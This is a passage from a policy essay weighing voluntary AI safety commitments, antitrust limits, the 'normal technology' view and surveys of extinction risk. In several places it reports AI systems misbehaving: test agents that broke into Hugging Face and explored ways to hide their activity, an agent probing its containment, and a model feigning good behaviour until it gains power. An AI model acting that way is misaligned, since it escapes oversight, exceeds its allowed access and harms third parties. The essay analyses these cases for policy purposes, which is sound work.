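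The administration has begun to put the Accord into practice. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the signatories on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold the first compliance review by a board committee by then.

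### Why voluntary measures might work better than law

Guidelines can change as fast as the technology. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the act entered into force only in August 2024. The Seoul signatories had nine months to publish their frameworks, and a company can revise its framework whenever a test reveals a new danger. Even advice to legislators goes out of date quickly. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that advances in AI had helped make an earlier House task force's proposals "obsolete". But a company can weaken its rules just as fast, so flexibility helps only if the company wants to be careful or outsiders are watching.

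Developers also know things that legislators don't, because they can study a model during training and they learn which filters fail and which tests a model can recognise as tests. A parliament writing capability thresholds in 2022 would have had little experience to draw on. Companies can try different thresholds and find out which ones work before a law imposes one on everybody. But the same knowledge lets a company choose tests its model will pass, which is the main reason for having an outside auditor.

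Companies in different countries can also make the same commitments without a treaty. The Seoul signatories included the main American developers, Zhipu AI of China, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Governments would probably have needed years to negotiate an equivalent treaty. But Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the original list, so the commitments did little to reassure Americans who feared that Chinese rivals would race ahead.

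Finally, guidelines can supply the wording and methods of later laws. The definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act closely follows the OECD's. Frontier safety frameworks began as company policies, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) reports that the 2023 commitments included a pledge to work with standards bodies. These bodies write technical specifications, such as how to run a test, that legislators can refer to instead of writing their own. On this view, voluntary measures help legislators find out what a good law would contain.

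### The recombinant DNA precedent

Biologists went through this sequence in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

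In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have combined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses with DNA that can multiply inside bacteria. No government had ordered this moratorium, but scientists appear to have respected it.

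About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Some experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, others needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and the most dangerous had to wait. AI researchers met at the same place in 2017. Frontier safety frameworks use much the same method, with stronger safeguards for greater dangers.

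In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, issued rules based on this approach. They set four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants, so the scientists' voluntary pause had led to enforceable conditions within two years. The rules did not bind private companies working without federal money. The NIH later relaxed the rules as experiments showed that the hazards were smaller than many had feared.

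Restraint was easier to achieve among the biologists than it is among AI developers. Most of the American laboratories depended on public grants, so the government could easily enforce the rules. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers. The government could attach conditions to its contracts with them, but they could survive without those contracts more easily than a university laboratory could without grants. The biologists also lost little beyond some months to the moratorium, because there was not yet a biotechnology industry with billions of dollars at stake.

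Altered bacteria were also easier to contain than AI. Biologists could work in sealed rooms with bacteria that died outside them. A capable AI agent might look for weaknesses in its containment, and companies give their agents access to outside systems because that makes them useful. Biologists could also test the danger safely by exposing laboratory animals to the bacteria, but no experiment of that kind would show how a superintelligence would behave.

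The precedent shows that scientists can stop voluntarily and write good rules before an accident happens. It gives much less reason to expect competing companies to do the same when stopping is expensive.

### What RAND's experts thought

The think tank RAND asked 24 US-based experts on AI technology and policy which of 11 categories of legal and policy measures would make an AI catastrophe less likely. The study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts can revise their judgments after seeing how the group responded, and ran for three rounds.

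The experts were not very optimistic about any of the categories. They rated most as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the end they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most. The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI.

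This supports voluntary measures, but the ratings also reflect feasibility. The experts thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, so a mandatory audit could rank low because Congress would not pass it, even if it would work well as law. The ranking is directly useful to an adviser planning for a hostile Congress, but it does not separately measure how well each measure would work if enacted, which a legislator deciding how to vote needs to know.

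Romanosky and colleagues also collected the answers in January and February 2025, before California and New York passed their laws on frontier AI, before the Hugging Face break-in and before the 2026 midterm elections. All of these could change an expert's view of what is feasible or necessary. The panel also had only 24 members, and other experts might have ranked the measures differently.

The top category is only partly voluntary. To encourage disclosure, Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from lawsuits when they look for flaws in a company's models. A company can promise not to sue, but protecting researchers from every company and from prosecutors requires a law.

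### Are principles too vague to settle anything?

Many guidelines are too general to settle a real case. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 of them in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019). They found broad agreement on five principles (transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy), but no principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed on what the shared principles meant and how to put them into practice.

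Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, asked researchers and philosophers about Asilomar principle 21. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, objected that the word "commensurate" might refer to the probability of a disaster, its size or the two multiplied together. His example was a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001 percent. If it would kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 80. Counting 10 trillion people who would otherwise live in the future raises that number to about 100,000. Principle 21 does not settle which figure a company should use, and the two would justify very different safety budgets.

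Nate Soares of MIRI had a different complaint about principle 21. He thought attention should go where it does the most good, which may not be the largest risk if little can be done about it. He also wanted the principle to state explicitly that many ways of building highly capable AI carry a considerable existential risk. A company that thinks the risk is negligible can accept the principle without changing what it does.

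Brent Mittelstadt, in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), explains why better-worded principles may not be enough. Medicine also relies on broad principles, but doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have long experience of applying them, and can lose their licence for misconduct. AI developers have no comparable duty to the people their products affect, and no professional body can bar them from practising. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* adds that, without transparency, the public has to trust "technology elites" to resolve the ambiguities reasonably.

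The objection about vagueness is much weaker against the newer commitments. A promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is either kept or broken, and the Seoul text requires thresholds specific enough for people to assess whether they have been breached. Vagueness also helps early on, since researchers who disagreed about the size of the risk could all accept principle 21 and argue about details later. Mittelstadt's point about accountability still applies, because breaking even a precise promise carries no penalty. The nearest substitute in the United States is consumer protection law, under which the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads the public about its own conduct. This gives companies a reason to keep their public promises, but also to word them loosely.

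### Do voluntary measures prevent better laws?

Critics also suspect that companies make these promises in order to avoid regulation, because legislators feel less pressure to act when an industry appears to be dealing with a problem itself. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposes. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the danger.

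Supporters can argue that voluntary commitments need not displace binding law. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, and the Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord "a start". Anthropic and OpenAI have also proposed federal laws. If Congress would not have acted anyway, the commitments have not displaced any legislation.

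The history of recombinant DNA research can support the case for either voluntary guidelines or binding law. In the late 1970s Congress considered several bills that would have extended the NIH rules to private laboratories, but passed none of them, partly because the existing rules seemed to be working. That did little harm because the danger turned out to be small. If AI is as dangerous as the signatories of the Statement on AI Risk fear, a similar delay in legislating could be disastrous. One way to judge a company's motives is by how it responds when a legislature proposes to make the company's promises compulsory. A company that hires outside auditors but lobbies against a law requiring them probably wants to keep the option of dismissing them.

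Negotiating rules privately with large companies also leaves other companies unable to follow guidelines they have not seen, and outsiders unable to tell whether anyone is following them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August meeting at which the White House discussed frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Smaller AI companies were unhappy that the resulting framework stayed private.

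### When rivals agree to slow down

The most useful promise against extinction risk might be a joint one, in which all the leading developers slow down together so that none falls behind the others. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) say a new phase of the AI debate began with Dario Amodei's September call for the industry to do this. But such an agreement may be illegal under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, without considering the reasons for them. An agreement to delay better models could closely resemble a limit on output.

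A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical code that forbade its members to compete on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that competitors cannot justify such a restriction under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would be making a similar argument.

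Courts also have reason to be suspicious when rivals cooperate on safety. In 1969 the US government accused the major carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution. They settled by agreeing not to restrain competition in developing the equipment. AI companies could likewise use a safety agreement to protect themselves from new competitors or to put off expensive safeguards.

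Other forms of cooperation are less risky. Companies can usually share information about dangerous behaviour or develop common tests, provided they don't use the meetings to coordinate prices or release dates. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, though a favourable answer does not stop private parties from suing. For an actual slowdown, it would be safest for Congress to grant an exemption or for the government to impose the pace itself, but both require legislation, which voluntary measures are supposed to make unnecessary. The Seoul commitments largely avoid the problem because each company sets its own threshold and decides when to stop, but this also leaves its rivals free to continue.

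## The case against precautionary rules

Opponents of precautionary rules would leave companies largely free to develop AI and would deal with harm where people use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the fullest version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control.

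### Why powerful AI might spread slowly

A laboratory can produce a much better model in a few months, but companies still have to build products with it and customers have to change how they work. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came once factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

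AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the diagnosis during testing but did not help with undiagnosed patients.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to loss of control, which they say happens when AI becomes more capable and then gains power, meaning the ability to change the world. They accept that capability may grow indefinitely, but would keep AI from gaining power. A company can give an AI system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and have it shut down automatically when it passes a safety limit. On this view, people can keep control of AI without first working out how to make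 a superintelligence safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a badly designed system to fail long before anyone trusts it with much responsibility. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from a shop, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned. One objection is that a clever system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. They treat such deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it. This response assumes that future research will make these methods work on systems far more capable than today's.

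The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of AI's economic effects but disagrees with them about its dangers. He writes that cars also changed the world, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

### Regulating uses and building defences

Opponents of precaution would regulate AI sector by sector. A medical regulator would deal with AI in hospitals and a transport regulator with driverless cars, and each could add rules as problems appeared. Financial regulators did this after the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading may have played a part, by introducing circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to Cruise, a driverless car company that expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. They admit that this reactive approach worked less well for social media, because the harm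 was hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative, free-market think tank in Washington, also recommends rules for specific applications. Its paper *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) criticises the European Union's AI Act for sorting applications by their expected risk, an approach that grew out of the precautionary principle. The paper calls this approach unsuitable for language models because they work differently from the older AI the method was designed for. Arbel and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion because language models have so many uses.

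James Broughel sets a stricter standard of evidence in *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank that campaigns against regulation. He asks regulators to show that a problem exists, with more than a few striking examples, before they define a goal, list the possible solutions and rank them. Until they have shown this, he prefers self-regulation, because companies have financial reasons to fix problems that damage their reputation.

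Extinction can't meet the first of those tests until it is too late to prevent. Broughel partly concedes this by writing that existential risks will probably need "special and potentially more aggressive solutions", but would still give them priority only once someone has shown that the danger is large enough.

Existing law can also punish a company after an accident. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual attorneys general are looking into the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues worry that talk of "rogue" agents gives OpenAI a defence by drawing attention away from what its managers decided.

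Liability is harder to assign when an AI agent divides a task among thousands of other agents and nobody can reconstruct which agent did what. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by three Harvard scholars to borrow from medieval English animal law. Under that law, owners were liable for dangerous dogs, but wolves had no owners, so people killed them. An AI that had escaped everyone's control would be more like a wolf, and a lawsuit would do little to stop it.

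The last part of the programme is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. It relies on defences that work whatever the source of the harm. AI may help a terrorist design a pathogen, but the terrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders, which also stops a terrorist who never used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and compulsory transparency for some developers, so they do not oppose all binding law.

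### A cyberattack under each approach

Kapoor and Narayanan compare restriction with resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, and criminals would use it to lock patient records and demand a ransom. A precautionary regulator would test the model and hold it back until its maker had added safeguards. Under a resilience policy, the government would help hospitals use the same kind of model to find and repair the flaws first, and would pay outside experts to report any that remained.

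Kapoor and Narayanan think restriction would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are close behind the best ones. They also have a precedent in programs that search for software flaws automatically, which have outperformed unaided experts for years and are free to anyone. These programs became mainly defensive tools because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. Undefended systems were still at risk on the early internet, where teenagers took down major shopping sites.

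An example with invented figures shows how the two approaches combine. Suppose criminals who have the model attempt 100 attacks a month, and half succeed. Restricting access keeps the model from them for six months. Repairing the hospitals' software also takes six months, after which only a tenth of attacks succeed.

| Policy | Successful attacks in two years |
|---|---|
| **Neither** | 1,200 |
| **Restriction only** | 900 |
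| **Resilience only** | 480 |
| **Both** | 180 |

Resilience works better than restriction here because its effect lasts. Combining the two works best, because restriction gives the hospitals time to make their repairs before the attacks begin. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a mild version of this argument, saying that government tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. A restriction that also kept the model from hospitals would lose some of the benefit.

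The result also depends on the hospitals repairing their software. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the US federal government is bad at. A president, by contrast, can restrict a model with a single order. Without the repairs, there would be 1,200 successful attacks instead of 480.

### Liberty, concentration and capture

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many scholars opposed California's SB 1047 for this reason. Requiring a licence to train AI models limits freedom in this way, but spending public money on better defences does not.

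Opponents of precautionary rules cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. The government imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Supporters of precaution can answer that a company building a system that might kill everyone imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it. If reasonable people disagree about the danger, the principle does not settle whether the state should protect the developer's freedom or everyone else's safety. The encryption case is also of limited use, because society could have recovered if the government had been right about the criminals.

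Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out restrictions. They call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal law-making. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they require. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut down two models had all three. A licensing law passed by Congress would at least avoid the third. The second feature applies much more clearly to rules against misuse, where a criminal abuses a company's product, than to rules against loss of control, where the company's own system does the damage.

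Restriction would also concentrate AI in fewer hands. In the 2000s so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a single worm could spread across the world. If a few licensed models supported most AI products, a flaw in one of them could be just as damaging, and fewer outside researchers could look for it. The companies and officials in charge would also gain power over everyone else. However, training a frontier model is already so expensive that few companies do it, so requiring those companies to hold a licence would concentrate AI less than banning the publication of weights. Narayanan and Kapoor admit a real conflict between guarding against a superintelligence, which favours central control, and guarding against human abuse of AI, which favours spreading it widely.

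Large companies may also shape the rules to keep out competitors, which is a form of regulatory capture. The American Enterprise Institute warns that precaution can justify protectionism. If audits and reports cost $20 million a year, for example, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of its revenue on compliance, but a start-up with $100 million spends 20 percent. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, an opinion article from September 2026, suggests that a slowdown would give some companies more time to make profits before selling shares to the public.

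Exempting small developers, as Anthropic's draft bill does, removes much of the unequal burden. But large companies could still write rules that they already meet and a growing rival would struggle to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the companies that fought SB 1047 were also protecting themselves. A legislator therefore has to judge a rule by what it requires and whom it covers, whoever proposed it.

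### Lives lost to caution

Precaution can also cause deaths by delaying something that would have prevented them. American regulators require long trials before they approve a drug. If a drug would save 20,000 people a year, a two-year delay leads to 40,000 deaths. These deaths attract less attention than deaths from a drug approved too early, so a cautious official has little reason to hurry.

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, applies this concern to AI in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). He fears that alarm about AI improving itself will lead to policies that ban progress in fields such as biomedicine. But he supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, because he thinks no amount of technological progress would be worth losing that control.

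The number of deaths a slower pace would cause is uncertain and depends on which models a rule covers. The argument that delay would cause deaths also fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how technology spreads. If hospitals need many years to make good use of the AI that already exists, holding back the newest model for six months should cause few deaths. Delay would cause many more if AI could soon invent treatments that doctors adopted quickly, but then AI would be spreading faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

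### Resilience needs survivors

Sector rules, liability and resilience all improve through failure, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Resilience usually means that a society keeps functioning after a shock, so against extinction it can help only by making the fatal shock less likely. Secure power grids and screened DNA orders may well do this, since they would also hinder an AI that was trying to kill people, but a defence that usually works may not be good enough when a single failure could kill everyone.

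In the hospital example, using both policies still leaves 180 successful attacks, which a health service can survive. Suppose instead that the 180 successes were AI systems escaping human control, and that each had a one in a thousand chance of being irreversible. The chance of at least one irreversible escape would be 1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰, or about 16 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that progress will be continuous, so dangerous behaviour will appear in minor forms while people can still correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the lessons from weak models may not hold for the first strong one. Slow adoption does not settle this disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that human attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology, and the same would be true of an AI that had escaped from a laboratory.

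Their support for openly released models is the hardest part of the programme to defend. They recommend such models because competition and wide access help defenders, but concede that releasing them could make a superintelligence harder to control. Policymakers should therefore proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Policymakers could change a subsidy or replace a regulator, but they could not recall weights people had already downloaded.

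### What the authors said after the Hugging Face break-in

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan revised part of their position. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking.

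The first admission weakens the case for regulating only how AI is used. In 2025 they argued that the risks come mainly from deployment, but OpenAI's test agents were not serving customers or working in a regulated sector when they attacked Hugging Face.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think events support their belief in continuity. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and known control methods would have prevented the break-in. But the margin of safety was uncomfortably small. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some agents explored ways to conceal what they were doing. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. The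 same article quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks similar events could easily happen in financial markets.

Kapoor and Narayanan now want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in ways of controlling agents, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They describe such standards as a key way to "pace the frontier", borrowing Dario Amodei's phrase. This brings them closer to supporters of precaution, because the standards would apply to developers before any product reached a customer.

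They have also set a limit on their theory. In a July conference speech, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said it holds "unless and until" the trend breaks, for example because AI begins to improve itself. He added in a September note that people are still a bottleneck in AI research and that this helps them stay in control. He suggested regulating the point at which AI begins to develop its successors without people, which he considers a better target than compute thresholds.

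In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic had removed the most useful evidence from the published report. People were still in charge during this doubling, so it is not the closed loop Narayanan has in mind. But a rule against that loop would have to take effect before any company had closed it and before anyone had seen the harm, which would make it precautionary by Kapoor and Narayanan's own definition.

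## Is the evidence of extinction risk strong enough to justify regulation?

Regulators can't wait to observe human extinction before deciding whether to prevent it, so the case for a rule has to rest on forecasts and on how today's AI systems behave. The most often quoted estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction is 10 percent. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that month that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

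### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore probability estimates for AI existential risk. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. A car insurer can look at thousands of drivers of the same age in the same city. Extinction by AI has no such class. People have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither shows how likely it is that someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

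Forecasters can also rely on a tested theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would ruin world agriculture. The danger from AI depends on future research and politics, for which no comparable model exists.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

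Forecasters' records on other questions are not enough to establish whose estimates of extinction risk to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But the two differ on only about one question in a hundred, and they score nearly the same on those questions. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

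Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages forecasters to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict others must justify the figures.

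### What survives of the argument

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Matthew Tokson (2024), a co-author of the Arbel paper on systemic regulation, thinks the reference class problem is exaggerated. He splits extinction into three steps and looks for precedents for each. Machines already surpass people at chess and many other tasks, which is evidence about whether they will surpass people at everything. Existing systems have pursued the wrong goal, like one that was told to sort data quickly and deleted it all. More capable species have also wiped out less capable ones. Since people came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. An analyst can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the three together.

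The following figures are invented. Each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone builds a superintelligence** | 20% | 80% |
| **Its goals conflict with human interests** | 10% | 50% |
| **It causes human extinction** | 5% | 50% |
| **All three** | 0.1% | 20% |

The two totals differ by a factor of 200, although no single step differs by more than a factor of ten. Splitting the question into steps shows where the estimates disagree, but the answer is still imprecise. Researchers can collect evidence on the first two steps by measuring abilities and testing for misaligned behaviour. The only evidence for the third step is an analogy with animals that displaced other animals, but people did not design those animals and had no chance to switch them off.

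Tokson also replies that regulators have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, though he concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater. He then recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This rule has the difficulties that Sunstein and others identified.

Defenders of forecasting argue, more modestly, that a number is clearer than a word such as "negligible", which one reader may take to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. Forecasts also show how opinion changes with the news. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still ruling out an invasion. And if people repeatedly misjudge how fast AI will improve,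 others have a reason to discount their longer-range predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects are useful. But nobody can check whether skill at making those forecasts carries over to predicting extinction.

Their criticism is right about point estimates. A legislator who sets a budget or a penalty by assuming that the risk is 10 percent is relying on a guess. But this does not mean that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such restrictions would probably increase existential risk is also a forecast without a reference class. In the first worked example on precaution, restriction was the better choice if the danger exceeded about 0.4 percent. Most of the tournament's experts put the risk above that figure, while about half of the superforecasters put it below. These estimates do not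 settle whether restriction is justified, but they also do not show that the danger is small enough to ignore.

A reader commenting on the essay adds that an official judging a rule needs to know how much it would reduce the risk, which an overall probability of doom does not show. One can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that people do nothing. For AI, it is unclear what "doing nothing" would mean, because companies work on controlling their systems anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions.

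### What the latest surveys found

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its standard question is how likely it is that future progress in AI will wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 1,321 people answered this version of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent.

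AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave one of at least 25 percent.

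AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 of them. The 51 percent who put the risk at 10 percent or more amount to about 760 people, fewer than 4 percent of those invited. Those who didn't respond may think the same, or they may have ignored the survey because they find the subject silly. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Katja Grace, who has led all four editions, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and thinks misunderstandings have led people to underrate it.

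The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts. Its survey of May and June 2026 asked about a different event, a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. Respondents had to assume either slow AI progress, in which AI is merely a capable assistant by 2030, or rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the medians in the last two rows below.

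| Who and when | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| **AI experts, 2022** | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| **Superforecasters, 2022** | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| **AI researchers, 2023** | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| **AI researchers, December 2024** | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| **AI experts, mid-2026** | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
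| **AI experts, mid-2026** | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |

The last two rows are not estimates of the chance of extinction, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. They are still more useful to a regulator than the other rows, because they link the risk to the speed of progress, which rules on pacing try to change. But they do not show that slowing AI down by law would cut the risk fivefold, because a world where progress is slow because AI research turns out to be hard differs from one where governments are holding back companies that could go faster.

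Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01 percent, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people mean different things by "doom". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the median answer of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. The models learned from texts in which people quote that figure, so their agreement adds no independent evidence.

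### How the wording changes the answer

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts worded its question about extinction risk differently for different respondents. Adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean estimate from 16.2 to 14.4 percent, as expected for a shorter period. But a version that asked only about disasters caused by human inability to control AI had a median of 10 percent, twice that of the general question. Respondents apparently gave higher estimates because naming loss of control made it easier to imagine, even though a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than a disaster with any cause.

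This matters for Tokson's claim that a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10 percent or more. IFLScience quotes the 2023 study's finding that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave extinction or disempowerment more than a 10 percent chance. When Tokson wrote, a majority held this view only under the most favourable wording. The later survey barely supports the claim.

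Timing questions show an even larger effect. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they said 2098, which is 56 years later, although the two questions describe nearly the same world.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions took the existential threat for granted. Researchers do answer differently when questions are open. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio mentions, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the other results, because someone may think extinction has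 a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something more likely or more immediate.

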